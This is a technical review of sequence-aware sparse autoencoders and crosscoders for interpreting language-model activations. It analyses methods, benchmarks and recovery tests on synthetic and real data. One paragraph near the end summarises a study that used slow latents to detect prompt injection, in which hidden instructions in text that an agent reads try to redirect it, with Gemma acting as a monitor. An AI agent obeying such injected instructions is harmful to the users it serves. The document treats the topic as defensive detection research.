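The predicted code is harder to interpret because it is dense. It has thousands of nonzero entries, roughly a hundred times its effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the codes of a text occupy. The effective rank is only about 20 to 30 for the predicted code, compared with about 400 for the new code. Lubana and colleagues see this low rank as an alternative kind of sparsity. It does make the code simpler than its thousands of entries suggest, but it does not identify individual features. Infinitely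 many sets of 25 directions span the same 25-dimensional space, and without a sparsity limit the loss does not favour the set that the model uses.

Most of the tests would also not detect a wrong choice. Rotating all the codes together does not change the cosine similarities between them, or the scores for slow and fast signals, which are built from those similarities. If a rotation mixed every feature in the predicted code with several others, the code would do just as well on the stories and the garden-path sentences, but it would have a poor MCC in a recovery test.

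A recovery test would also need a rule for combining the two codes. Suppose TFA works perfectly on a passage of 200 French tokens. The new code is active for French at the first token, the predicted code represents it at the other 199, and the latent's direction is exactly right. If the experimenter computed F1 from the sparse new code alone, as for an SAE, precision would be 1, recall 0.005 and F1 about 0.01. Summing the codes would avoid this, but the experimenter would then have to choose a threshold for the predicted code's many small entries.

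### What the predictor could learn from independent tokens

If every activation were drawn independently, a true forecaster could learn only the average activation. That would help little on SynthSAEBench, where the firing rates imply that the average accounts for only a few per cent of a typical activation's squared length. TFA would then be close to an ordinary SAE with a somewhat better offset.

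TFA's predictor can also copy the current feature from an earlier token, because its attention weights depend on the current activation. Suppose there are ten perpendicular features and each token has exactly one of them, picked at random with strength 1. After 50 tokens, the chance that the current feature has appeared before is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Attention can find an earlier token with the same feature and copy its code. The predicted part would then reconstruct nearly every activation, although the earlier tokens carry no information about the current one. The loss encourages this because the sparsity limit doesn't apply to the predicted code. Copying would work less well on SynthSAEBench, where about 34 features are active at once and no earlier token is likely to share more than a few of them.

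A large predicted part therefore does not prove dependence between tokens, in synthetic data or in text. A simple control would give a trained TFA the current activation with earlier activations from an unrelated text. Anything the predictor still reconstructs must come from the shared offset and chance matches, so only the improvement with the real context would measure dependence. Lubana and colleagues report no such control for TFA. In a recovery test, the experimenter could run the same control on planted features that last for a known number of tokens, and check whether the real context improves the predicted code's F1 on those features.

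## Can a dictionary learn how long each feature lasts?

The T-SAE and TFA fix in advance which part of the dictionary should hold lasting information. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues instead learns a number for each latent that sets how much of the latent's strength carries over from one token to the next. These numbers put latents in roughly the right order of persistence, and the dictionary reconstructs activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. But for most latents, almost all of the carried-over strength fades within two or three tokens, and the evidence that the slower-fading latents match single features of the model is weak.

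### A latent with a memory

The encoder is the same as in a BatchTopK SAE. It reads the current activation and computes a list of inputs a(t), of which about 20 per token are nonzero. Each latent also has a state h(t), which is a running average of its inputs:

h(t) = c h(t − 1) + (1 − c) a(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, x̂(t) = V h(t) + b. The sparsity limit applies only to the inputs.

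Each latent has its own coefficient c between 0 and 0.999. At c = 0, the state equals the current input, and the latent works as it would in an ordinary SAE. At c = 0.999, the state takes 693 tokens to lose half its value. Training uses runs of 256 consecutive tokens, and every state starts each run at 0. The loss has no term that directly favors slow latents, so a coefficient grows only if carrying the state forward improves reconstruction.

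Suppose that c = 0.9 and a latent receives an input of 1 for ten tokens, then 0. Its state is 0.1 after the first token, 0.19 after the second and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 after the tenth. Ten tokens after the input stops, it is still 0.65 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.23. If the feature had strength 1 for the ten tokens and 0 after that, the state would be too low during those tokens and too high afterwards. The squared errors total about 5.6, compared with 10 for a dictionary that omits the feature.

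Better inputs can repair the beginning. To give the state a desired value s(t), the input must be

a(t) = (s(t) − c s(t − 1)) / (1 − c)

Holding the state at 1 from the first token therefore requires an input of 10 at that token and 1 at each later one. The encoder may be unable to produce these inputs because it receives only the current activation, in which the feature is equally strong at the first and second tokens. To produce them, it would need the activation to also indicate whether the passage has just begun.

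The end is worse, because dropping the state from 1 to 0 would require an input of −9, and inputs can't be negative. The state instead falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and this tail alone adds a squared error of 4.3. A large coefficient therefore fits features that end abruptly badly, however good the encoder is.

A large coefficient can still be worthwhile because of the sparsity limit. With c = 0, the latent must take up one of the active places at all ten tokens. With c = 0.9, a single input of 10 at the first token produces the states 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. This leaves a place free for another latent at each of the other nine tokens, with a total squared error of 2.2, including the tail. An ordinary SAE has to use a place for French at every token of a French passage.

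### Independent tokens

On independently drawn tokens there is nothing to save. Let s(t) be the strength of a planted feature, drawn afresh at each token with variance v, and suppose that the encoder detects it perfectly, so a(t) = s(t). After many tokens, the state has variance v(1 − c)/(1 + c), and its covariance with the current strength is (1 − c)v. Even with the best rescaling and offset, it explains only this share of the feature's variance:

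(1 − c)² v² / (v × v(1 − c)/(1 + c)) = 1 − c²

At c = 0.9 that is 19%. The share is highest at c = 0, where the latent has no memory.

The same holds for a whole dictionary with an imperfect encoder, because the old state h(t − 1) adds only noise and an average, and the offset b can supply that average without memory. The best Persistent SAE for such data is therefore a BatchTopK SAE.

Training might not bring a coefficient c all the way to 0. The share of variance lost is c², which is only 0.25% at c = 0.05, so the pressure to shrink the coefficient weakens as it approaches 0. Training a second Persistent SAE on shuffled tokens would show how much of a coefficient learned from text reflects token order.

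### The coefficients learned from text

Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B as their other dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, the median coefficient is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile is about 0.44. At least 95% of latents therefore lose more than half of their state at every token, and a typical one keeps less than 2% after two tokens. Even the latents that Luo and colleagues call slow, the 1% with the largest coefficients, can lose their state fairly quickly. One example from Gemma responds to cosmology terms and has a coefficient of 0.92, so its state halves about every eight tokens.

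To check the coefficients against measured persistence, Luo and colleagues divided the latents into five equal groups by coefficient and computed the same persistence score as for ordinary SAEs. In both models, groups with larger coefficients had higher median scores across the lags. This is good evidence that the coefficients reflect something in the model, because the score comes from the activations, not the smoothed states. The T-SAE's two groups were not clearly separated on this measure.

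However, the agreement is only about order, not duration. In an earlier version of the paper, the median score for a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M is 0.62 after one token and 0.16 after 64. A state with a coefficient of 0.13 keeps 13% after one token and 0.03% after four. The mismatch probably arises because each activation already contains much of the lasting information, which leaves little for a memory to add. A small coefficient may therefore belong to a feature that lasts for pages, so a benchmark designer shouldn't use the coefficients to estimate how long features last.

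The distribution of coefficients changes little with initialisation or the length of the training runs. Five ways of initialising the coefficients, including starting values of 0.1 and 0.9, gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the runs from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. Giving each latent its own coefficient matters more. When the whole dictionary shared one coefficient, its value settled at about 0.04, which would suggest that memory is almost useless. With 100 coefficients, each shared by about 164 latents, the 95th percentile was about 0.18, compared with 0.44 when each latent had its own.

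The coefficients were larger for larger language models. Among the Pythia models, the median rose from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models can track longer dependencies and devote more features to them. However, every dictionary had the same number of latents and the same limit of about 20 active ones. If 20 latents leave more of a large model's activation unexplained, freeing one of them by carrying a state forward would help more in a large model, even if its features last no longer. Repeating the comparison with limits that leave the same share of variance unexplained in every model would help separate these explanations.

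### Reconstruction, smoothness and explanations

In the table comparing the dictionaries, live latents are those that fire at least once in the evaluation. Smoothness is the measure Bhalla and colleagues introduced, and lower is better. The explanation score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firings from a short description of the latent. Cells with three values give results for all latents, the slow group and the fast group, in that order. For the Persistent SAE, the slow group is the slowest 1% of latents and the fast group is the fastest 50%. For the other two dictionaries, the slow group is the first 20% of the dictionary and the fast group is the rest.

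| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Live latents | Smoothness | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.93 |
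| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.11 / 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.79 / 0.89 |

For Gemma, the variance explained comes from a later version of the paper than the other columns. The revision raised the Persistent SAE's score from 0.66 to 0.73 and the T-SAE's from 0.62 to 0.70, so differences of a few hundredths between dictionaries are weak evidence that one is better. The Persistent SAE reconstructs about as well as the others and keeps over 90% of its latents alive. The T-SAE does worse here than in its own paper, where it lost at most 0.01 of the variance. In this comparison, a fifth to a quarter of its latents never fire.

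The slow latents of the Persistent SAE are by far the smoothest, but the recurrence multiplies every change in a latent's input by 1 − c, so Luo and colleagues also measured the inputs. The inputs to slow latents score 0.21 on Pythia and 0.26 on Gemma, rougher than the latents of any ordinary SAE in the comparison. The slow latents' smoothness therefore comes entirely from averaging over time, and much of the smoothness of TFA's predicted code may too.

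Luo and colleagues summarise each dictionary's explanation scores by taking the best of three values. This gives the Persistent SAE 0.93 on Pythia, ahead of BatchTopK at 0.91, but the 0.93 is for only the fast half of the dictionary. Over all its latents, the Persistent SAE scores 0.86, the lowest of the four dictionaries, although the differences are small.

Fast latents are easy to describe because many respond to a fixed string, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "function" in JavaScript. Slow latents score lower, especially on Gemma. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the test, because it checks single tokens while slow latents respond to topics spread over a passage. They also found that latents with large coefficients receive inputs unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions. These positions would be hard to predict from a description like "cosmology", even if the latent's state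 followed the topic perfectly.

This defence is plausible but untested, because the judge predicted only the inputs, not the states. A fairer test of a slow latent would be to have the judge predict where its state is high. If the scores stayed low, the simpler explanation would be that slow latents mix several features.

### A state with hundreds of entries

The sparsity limit does not cover the state, which has 476 nonzero entries per token on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, compared with about 22 inputs. Most of these entries are left over from earlier tokens. At a coefficient of 0.13, for example, a state of 10 falls to 0.17 within two tokens but still counts as nonzero.

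A dictionary that decodes from 500 numbers might reconstruct well just because it has more numbers to use. To test this, Luo and colleagues set all but the largest entries at each token to zero. The table gives the variance explained with 20 entries and with all of them.

| Dictionary | Pythia, 20 | Pythia, all | Gemma, 20 | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
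| Matryoshka | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.694 | 0.707 |
| T-SAE | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| TFA | 0.238 | 0.913 | 0.294 | 0.623 |

The hundreds of small entries contribute very little. The Persistent SAE reaches 0.931 and 0.718 with only 40 entries. With 20, it is slightly behind BatchTopK on Pythia and 0.028 behind on Gemma, so the claim that it reconstructs equally well from the same number of entries is slightly overstated. Its encoder also supplies about 15% more inputs per token than the BatchTopK SAE's.

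The dense state complicates a recovery test. In the example with c = 0.9, the input is active on exactly the ten tokens that contain the feature, so its F1 is 1. The state stays above zero long afterwards, so counting every nonzero value as a firing would give very low precision. With a threshold of 0.5, the state fires from the seventh to the twelfth token, and its F1 is 0.5. For detection, it is better to score the input, at least when the encoder can recognise the feature from one activation.

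### The comparison with TFA

Luo and colleagues leave TFA out of their main comparison and discuss it in an appendix. They regard the T-SAE as the closest baseline. TFA models the relation between tokens in its attention layer, not in its latents.

The Persistent SAE adds 16,384 coefficients to an ordinary SAE, while TFA adds about 1.07 billion parameters, as many as four square matrices with a row and a column for every latent. On Pythia, this makes TFA 43 times as large as an ordinary SAE. Lubana and colleagues report that TFA reconstructs about as well with much narrower matrices in its attention layer, so the method does not need all of these parameters.

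When trained on the same number of tokens, TFA explained 0.91 of the variance on Pythia and 0.62 on Gemma, while the Persistent SAE explained 0.93 and 0.73. This conflicts with Lubana and colleagues' own result, in which TFA matched BatchTopK on Gemma. They trained on one billion tokens, twice as many as Luo and colleagues, and a dictionary with over a billion parameters may need more data. TFA's two codes also compete during training, and the outcome could differ between the two studies. TFA's sparse code had the lowest explanation scores in the comparison, 0.74 and 0.78.

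Unlike the Persistent SAE, TFA can let one latent's past activity contribute to another latent. Luo and colleagues tested whether such links would help by extending their earlier correction of a fixed BatchTopK SAE, which used strengths from earlier tokens. Each past latent could now add the directions of eight others as well as its own. Links to the latents with the nearest directions removed more error than links to latents that often fire close by in the text, which did only slightly better than links to random latents with the same overlap in direction. This supports a separate memory for each latent, at least for reconstruction. But latents with very similar directions may be fragments of one feature, in which case a shared memory would suit it better.

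The coefficients are also fixed after training, so no latent can clear its state when one article ends and a new one begins. The old value has to fade over the following tokens.

### Following the subject of a text

The main evidence for the slow latents comes from a test in which Luo and colleagues joined equal-length passages from MMLU questions on five subjects. At each token, a linear probe predicted the subject of the current passage from some or all of the latents. They split the training and test data by document and measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random token from a subject above a random token from another subject. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

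An alternative is to smooth the latents of a finished BatchTopK SAE over time. Luo and colleagues tried this on Gemma, both with one fixed coefficient for all latents and with a separate coefficient for each latent, learned while the encoder stayed frozen. For the smoothed SAEs, the table shows the versions with a refitted decoder.

| Dictionary | Order in which latents enter the probe | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of latents | AUC with all latents |
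|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, smoothed with c = 0.9 | random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, smoothed with learned c | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents, 164 in all, contain nearly all the subject information that a probe can find in the whole dictionary. Choosing latents using the subject labels was barely more efficient. Learning the coefficients after training does not produce such a group, so the encoder and directions evidently have to adapt to the memory. The comparison somewhat favours joint training, because Luo and colleagues fitted the post-training coefficients on only 890,000 tokens.

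Simple smoothing works better if the aim is only to follow the subject. With all latents available, the BatchTopK SAE smoothed with c = 0.9 reaches 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. Its poor reconstruction need not matter, since a researcher could keep the original latents for reconstruction and smooth a copy for tracking the context. The Persistent SAE adds a compact group of latents that researchers can find without labels. Even on this point, the table puts fixed smoothing at a disadvantage, because its latents enter the probe in random order. A fairer test would rank them by the correlation of each latent's strength between neighbouring tokens, which also needs no labels.

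Luo and colleagues also studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. For up to 350 tokens after the injection, a probe on the slow states kept a clearer signal of it than probes on fast latents or ordinary SAEs did. Pushing Gemma's activations along the slow latents' directions made Gemma more likely to flag the transcript, but Gemma was only an outside monitor, so the experiment does not show an effect on the agent.

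None of these results requires a slow latent to match one feature of the model. A probe can add up weak evidence from 164 latents, each of which mixes several topics. Luo and colleagues conclude that groups of latents hold the subject information. For each latent, they found the eight others that fired near it most often relative to chance, and called these its partners. The partners were more active when a new document continued the old subject than when it changed the subject, and this difference was larger for the partners than for the latent itself.

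The way they chose the partners may exaggerate that difference. Ranking latents by how much more often than chance they fire together favours latents tied to a particular topic, while the starting latents could represent anything, including commas. Individual slow latents might therefore be more specific than this experiment suggests. An experimenter could settle this by planting features and comparing each slow latent's direction with that of the feature it should represent.

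## How do sequence-aware dictionaries perform when the true features are known?

Researchers have rarely tested sequence-aware dictionaries on data whose features they know. Temporal crosscoders, whose latents each read and reconstruct several token positions at once, performed best in both synthetic settings of one benchmark. But their developers also designed the benchmark, and its noise and feature durations could easily determine which method performs best. A method that learns how concepts influence later concepts scores well on its own synthetic data, but a wrong solution would score almost as well there. Transformers trained on a known random process provide more realistic activations, but recent tests of this kind have used only ordinary SAEs.

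### From layers to token positions

A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to study features that persist across many layers of a model. Separate SAEs for each layer find such a feature repeatedly, while a crosscoder can represent it with one latent, even if the feature's direction changes from layer to layer.

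A temporal crosscoder replaces the layers with token positions. For a window of T tokens starting at token t, the encoder and decoder become

f = ReLU(Σₖ Wₖ x(t + k) + e)

x̂(t + k) = Vₖ f + bₖ

where k runs from 0 to T − 1. Each position has its own weight matrices Wₖ and Vₖ, but the whole window shares one list of latent strengths f. A latent therefore has T directions and a single strength. The loss is

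Σₖ ‖x(t + k) − x̂(t + k)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ Σₖ ‖vₖⱼ‖

where vₖⱼ is the direction of latent j at position k, which can have any length. These formulas translate the layer version directly. The abstract of *Crosscoding Through Time*, which introduces temporal crosscoders, does not specify the window length or the sparsity rule.

The sparsity rule matters because sharing a latent does not by itself reduce the penalty on a lasting feature. Suppose a feature has strength 5 at all five tokens of a window. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the feature adds 5λ at each token, or 25λ in total. The crosscoder can use one latent with strength 5 and a direction of length 1 at every position, but the lengths add up to 5, so the penalty is again 25λ. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form partly to make the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They also describe an alternative that treats a latent's directions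 as one long vector, which here would have length √5 and reduce the penalty to 11.2λ. Sharing would help most under a TopK rule, because the feature would use one active latent instead of five.

The crosscoder is also larger. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million weights, while a crosscoder with the same number of latents and a five-token window has about 377 million. Processing one window takes about five times as much compute as processing one token with the SAE. The compute per token is therefore about the same if the windows don't overlap, and about five times as high if a new window starts at every token.

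The crosscoder's advantage can depend on what the experimenter holds equal. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for all 18 layers of a model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss. The same issue applies to comparisons across token positions, where the experimenter must also choose how to match sparsity. An SAE with 20 active latents per token uses 100 in a window of five tokens, so limiting a crosscoder to 20 per window would be a very different test from limiting it to 100.

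### Short features in a long window

A latent that spans five positions suits a feature that lasts for at least five tokens. A feature that fires on a single token, such as one for the name Marie, can appear at any of the five positions, and the reconstruction must contain its direction only at that position. The five possible positions give five linearly independent patterns, so the dictionary needs at least five latents to reproduce them all. Overlapping the windows does not reduce this number, because each window must still reconstruct all its positions.

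Independent sampling would therefore put a temporal crosscoder at a severe disadvantage. On SynthSAEBench, a planted feature can be active at any combination of the five positions, so the crosscoder needs five latents to cover it. With 4,096 latents, a crosscoder could cover only 819 features, while an SAE of that size could cover 4,096. Even if every direction were exact, the crosscoder's MCC would be about 0.32, because the four duplicate latents for each feature would have to match other features, at a similarity of around 0.15. With five times as many latents, the crosscoder could cover as many features as the SAE, but it would have 25 times as many weights as the SAE.

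On text, the result depends on the mix of features. A crosscoder uses fewer active latents for features that fill its windows but needs extra latents for those that don't. Runs that begin or end in the middle of a window are hard to represent, because a latent with five equally long directions would reconstruct the feature at positions where it is absent. A generator whose planted features all last much longer than the window would hide this weakness.

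### Results on TempBench

TempBench, the benchmark that accompanies temporal crosscoders, has two synthetic settings and four real-world ones. Temporal crosscoders beat both conventional and other sequence-aware dictionaries in both synthetic settings and two of the real-world ones. In the other two, at least one competitor matched or beat them.

The abstract of *Crosscoding Through Time* gives no synthetic scores and does not describe the hidden processes behind the synthetic data, the noise or the measure of recovery. It also does not name the competing dictionaries, so it is unclear whether they include the T-SAE, TFA or the Persistent SAE, or had equal training data and computation. The synthetic results are therefore evidence that temporal crosscoders can recover some planted structure better than other dictionaries, but not that they would do so on features like those of a language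 model.

Noise alone could determine which method performs best. When planted features last for several tokens but the noise is independent at each token, any method that reads several tokens has a large advantage. For example, suppose a feature has strength 1 when it is present, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a detector fires when the measured strength exceeds 0.5. The detector is wrong on 16% of tokens when it reads them one at a time. If it can average five tokens on which the feature is either present throughout or absent throughout, its error rate falls to 1.3%.

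Sequence-aware dictionaries may gain less on real activations. Much of the noise along a feature's direction comes from other active features, and averaging across tokens does not remove that noise if those features last as long as the one being detected. On SynthSAEBench, probes detect common features almost perfectly from single activations, so using a window of tokens would improve detection little even if the features persisted across tokens. A more informative benchmark would vary noise and persistence separately, using a generator that keeps the distribution of single activations fixed as persistence changes.

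In the most striking real-world result, temporal crosscoders detect backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and are 15% more effective at inducing it. Backtracking is when a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and returns to an earlier step. It is unclear whether the 40% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the SAE detected half of all cases, the crosscoder would detect 70% under the first reading and 90% under the second.

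A window also gives a detector more chances to fire. If an SAE latent has an independent 10% chance of firing on each token around a backtrack, it fires at least once in five tokens 41% of the time. A fair comparison would let the SAE combine its latents over the same window and set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate. The advantage in inducing backtracking is harder to explain this way, because it requires directions that change the model's behaviour. But a crosscoder supplies a different direction for each position, and an experimenter could also build such a sequence from ordinary SAE latents.

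### Concepts that influence later concepts

Song and colleagues use a different kind of sequence-aware dictionary. In their model, a concept's strength depends on concepts at earlier tokens and on other concepts at the same token:

z(t) = Σ_τ B_τ z(t − τ) + M z(t) + ε(t)

x(t) = A z(t)

Here z(t) lists the concepts' strengths, and the columns of A are their directions. The matrices B_τ hold time-delayed relations, such as the one from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts. M holds same-time relations, such as the one from a month to a full date, and ε(t) is whatever is new at token t. A linear encoder estimates z(t) from x(t). The loss adds the reconstruction error, the absolute values of the estimated ε(t), and L1 penalties on the entries of B_τ and M.

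The first version of the paper took its guarantee of recovery from a general theorem about nonlinear mixtures. In the final version, Song and colleagues replaced it because one of the theorem's conditions cannot hold in a linear model. The new theorem requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, a process whose strengths do not grow without limit, and independent noise with at most one Gaussian component. There are some further technical conditions. Even then, the data determine the model only up to

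Â = A S

I − M̂ = P (I − M) S

B̂_τ = P B_τ S

where the hats mark the estimates, P reorders the concepts and may flip their signs, and S can be any invertible matrix that leaves M̂ with a zero diagonal.

S leaves enough freedom for models with different directions to produce the same activations. Suppose "golden retriever" passes its full strength on to "dog" at the same token, and their directions r and d are perpendicular. Each new unit of "golden retriever" then adds r + d to the activation. A model with no same-time relation can produce exactly the same activations if its first concept has the direction r + d. That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to r, but the second direction is correct, so the wrong model still has an MCC of 0.85.

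Song and colleagues add a condition on M and a preference for sparse M, but these do not rule out the wrong model in this example, as they argue they should. The example meets their condition, and the wrong model has no same-time relations, so its M is sparser than the true one. Setting S to the inverse of I − M always removes every same-time relation. A preference for sparse B_τ can help, because removing M tends to create extra time-delayed relations. If each of the two concepts depends only on its own past, the wrong model has one additional relation, from past "golden retriever" to present "dog". The true model then has one more same-time relation and one fewer time-delayed relation, so the choice between the models depends on the weights of the two penalties.

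### The synthetic tests of these relations

In a test with three concepts, Song and colleagues report that their method recovered both matrices precisely. This is surprising because, in the first version of the paper, the penalty on M was 100,000 times as heavy as the penalty on B, which makes the stated loss lower for the model without same-time relations. The success probably depends on where training started or stopped. The test also breaks the condition on growth, since its strengths would increase without limit in a long sequence, but this does little harm because each sequence has only two tokens.

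Larger tests used between 128 and 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, and the MCC stayed at about 0.9. This MCC is the average correlation between true and estimated strengths, not the similarity between directions. The concepts formed a chain, in which each one passed half of its strength on to the next at the same token. Ignoring the chain would leave an estimate u of each concept's strength without the part passed on from its neighbour:

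zᵢ = uᵢ + 0.5 zᵢ₋₁

If the uᵢ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the variance of zᵢ far along the chain is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3, and the correlation between uᵢ and zᵢ is 1/√(4/3), or 0.87. A method that missed every same-time relation could therefore score almost as well as the method Song and colleagues tested.

The generator avoids some of the main difficulties of a language model. It has no superposition, and nearly all its concepts have nonzero strength at every token. The test compared the linear method with IDOL and iCITRIS, two more general methods for learning causal relations between hidden variables. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS failed beyond 16. This is good evidence that the linear method scales better, but it doesn't show that using the order of tokens improves recovery.

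Independent component analysis (ICA) on single activations would be a better baseline for that purpose. The three-concept test draws the first token's strengths from a uniform distribution, which is non-Gaussian, before any relation acts on them. If the generator draws these strengths independently, ICA could find the directions from the first tokens alone. A sequence-aware method should at least match that result.

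For text, Song and colleagues chose pairs of concepts that should have a time-delayed relation and divided each pair's coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients. On legal texts, their method scored 19.95 and a regression on the latents of an ordinary SAE scored 0.54. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 on XML files, and 2.66 and 0.74 on emails.

Both sparsity and correct relations raise these scores. If a coefficient is 0.5 and the others have a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 1. A penalty that sets 99% of the others to zero and leaves the rest unchanged would cut their standard deviation to 0.05 and raise the score to 10, although the relation is no stronger. Song and colleagues penalised the coefficients in their model but do not mention a penalty in the baseline regression. The rank of the expected pair among all pairs would be a fairer measure.

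Their model is also much bigger than an SAE. With 3,072 latents and delays of up to 20 tokens, the time-delayed relations alone have 189 million coefficients, while an SAE of the same width for Pythia-160M has about 4.7 million weights. The two kinds of dictionary performed similarly on SAEBench, so the extra parameters bring no clear benefit unless the goal is to study the relations themselves.

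### Beliefs about a hidden process

If experimenters train a transformer on sequences from a known random process, they can test dictionaries without choosing how features appear in the activations. The process is often a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The transformer receives only the tokens, so to predict the next one well, it needs to estimate the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief, and the experimenter can compute the correct one exactly.

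Suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at a random point and sees a 1 may be looking at the fixed 1, with probability 2/3, or at a random bit, with probability 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, the first must have been fixed and the second random. If the next token is a 0, the two possibilities become equally likely.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-layer transformer trained on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The correct beliefs about the hidden state can be plotted as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and together these points form a fractal. A linear map from the final layer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs reproduced this fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled the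 pairing of inputs and beliefs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

This shows that the activations contain the belief, but the researchers used the correct beliefs to fit the map, while a dictionary has to find the relevant directions without them. The test also differs from one with planted features, because nobody knows whether the transformer represents a belief with one direction per state or in some other way.

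Formal languages offer a similar test because some properties of the input can be computed, such as how deeply each token is nested in a language of balanced brackets. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that had learned such languages. They often found interpretable latents, but the results were sensitive to the training setup. Latents that correlated with a property of the input did not always affect the model's computation.

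### What an untrained transformer already contains

Some of the known structure may be in the activations before the transformer is trained. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The method sorts single activations into four clusters, matches the clusters to the hidden states, and estimates how often one state follows another in new sequences. The table gives the error in the estimated transition probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate.

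| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The clustering ignores token order, yet it recovers much of how the states follow one another when the tokens reveal them clearly. A method can therefore capture sequential dependence without using it in training. But an untrained transformer gave nearly the same result when the tokens were this clear, and training the transformer made a clear difference only in the middle case. For beliefs, training the transformer brought no reliable advantage, and a linear probe on the last four tokens did at least as well as a probe on the activations. Any recovery test on a trained transformer therefore needs an untrained one as a control.

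X also tried an SAE with 128 latents, which did not improve the estimated transitions. This is weak evidence against SAEs because the SAE trained for only two passes on 480 sequences of 40 tokens, or about 19,200 activations.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tested SAEs on a harder problem, but in a setup more favorable to them. The training data combined five independent processes, and each of the 432 possible tokens encoded one symbol from each process. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Levinson trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents on the transformer's 128-dimensional activations, then grouped latents whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace.

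Each of the five processes matched a different group of latents. Linear regression from a group to the correct beliefs explained 31% to 89% of the beliefs' variance on new data, with a mean of 61%. A token-wise dictionary can thus find at least part of a quantity that depends on the whole preceding sequence. These figures come from the best of many settings, including 13 sparsity limits, so they may be somewhat optimistic. An untrained control would show how much of the variance comes from the current token alone.

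In the best group, latents fired in different regions of the belief triangle, much as SAE latents divide a ring of weekdays into arcs. Single latents did not correspond to single hidden states, so an MCC that paired each latent with one hidden state could give this dictionary a low score even though the group represents the belief well. A recovery test of this kind should therefore score groups of latents as well as individual ones.

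### Reading ahead

Neither X nor Levinson included a sequence-aware dictionary. If a transformer represents the correct belief in full, that belief already contains everything the earlier tokens reveal about the current hidden state. Using earlier activations could then help a dictionary only by reducing noise or finding better directions. It could help more if the transformer's belief were incomplete.

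A temporal crosscoder can also use later tokens, which could make its score misleading. In the process with the pattern 0, 1, random bit, a window that contains two 1s in a row reveals that the first was the fixed one. A latent could detect this perfectly, but at the first 1 the transformer could be only 2/3 sure that it was the fixed one. If the experimenter scored detection of the true hidden state, the crosscoder would beat both the transformer and every token-wise dictionary. Scoring the latents against the transformer's correct belief at each token would expose the advantage the crosscoder gets from later tokens.

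The encoder can also exclude later tokens. Lindsey and colleagues tested a similar restriction across layers, with each latent reading from one layer and reconstructing that layer and all later ones. This dictionary needed three to four times as many latents to match an unrestricted crosscoder. In the equivalent for text, each latent would read one token and reconstruct it and the tokens that follow. The latents could still represent lasting features, but their strengths would depend only on information the model had when it processed that token.
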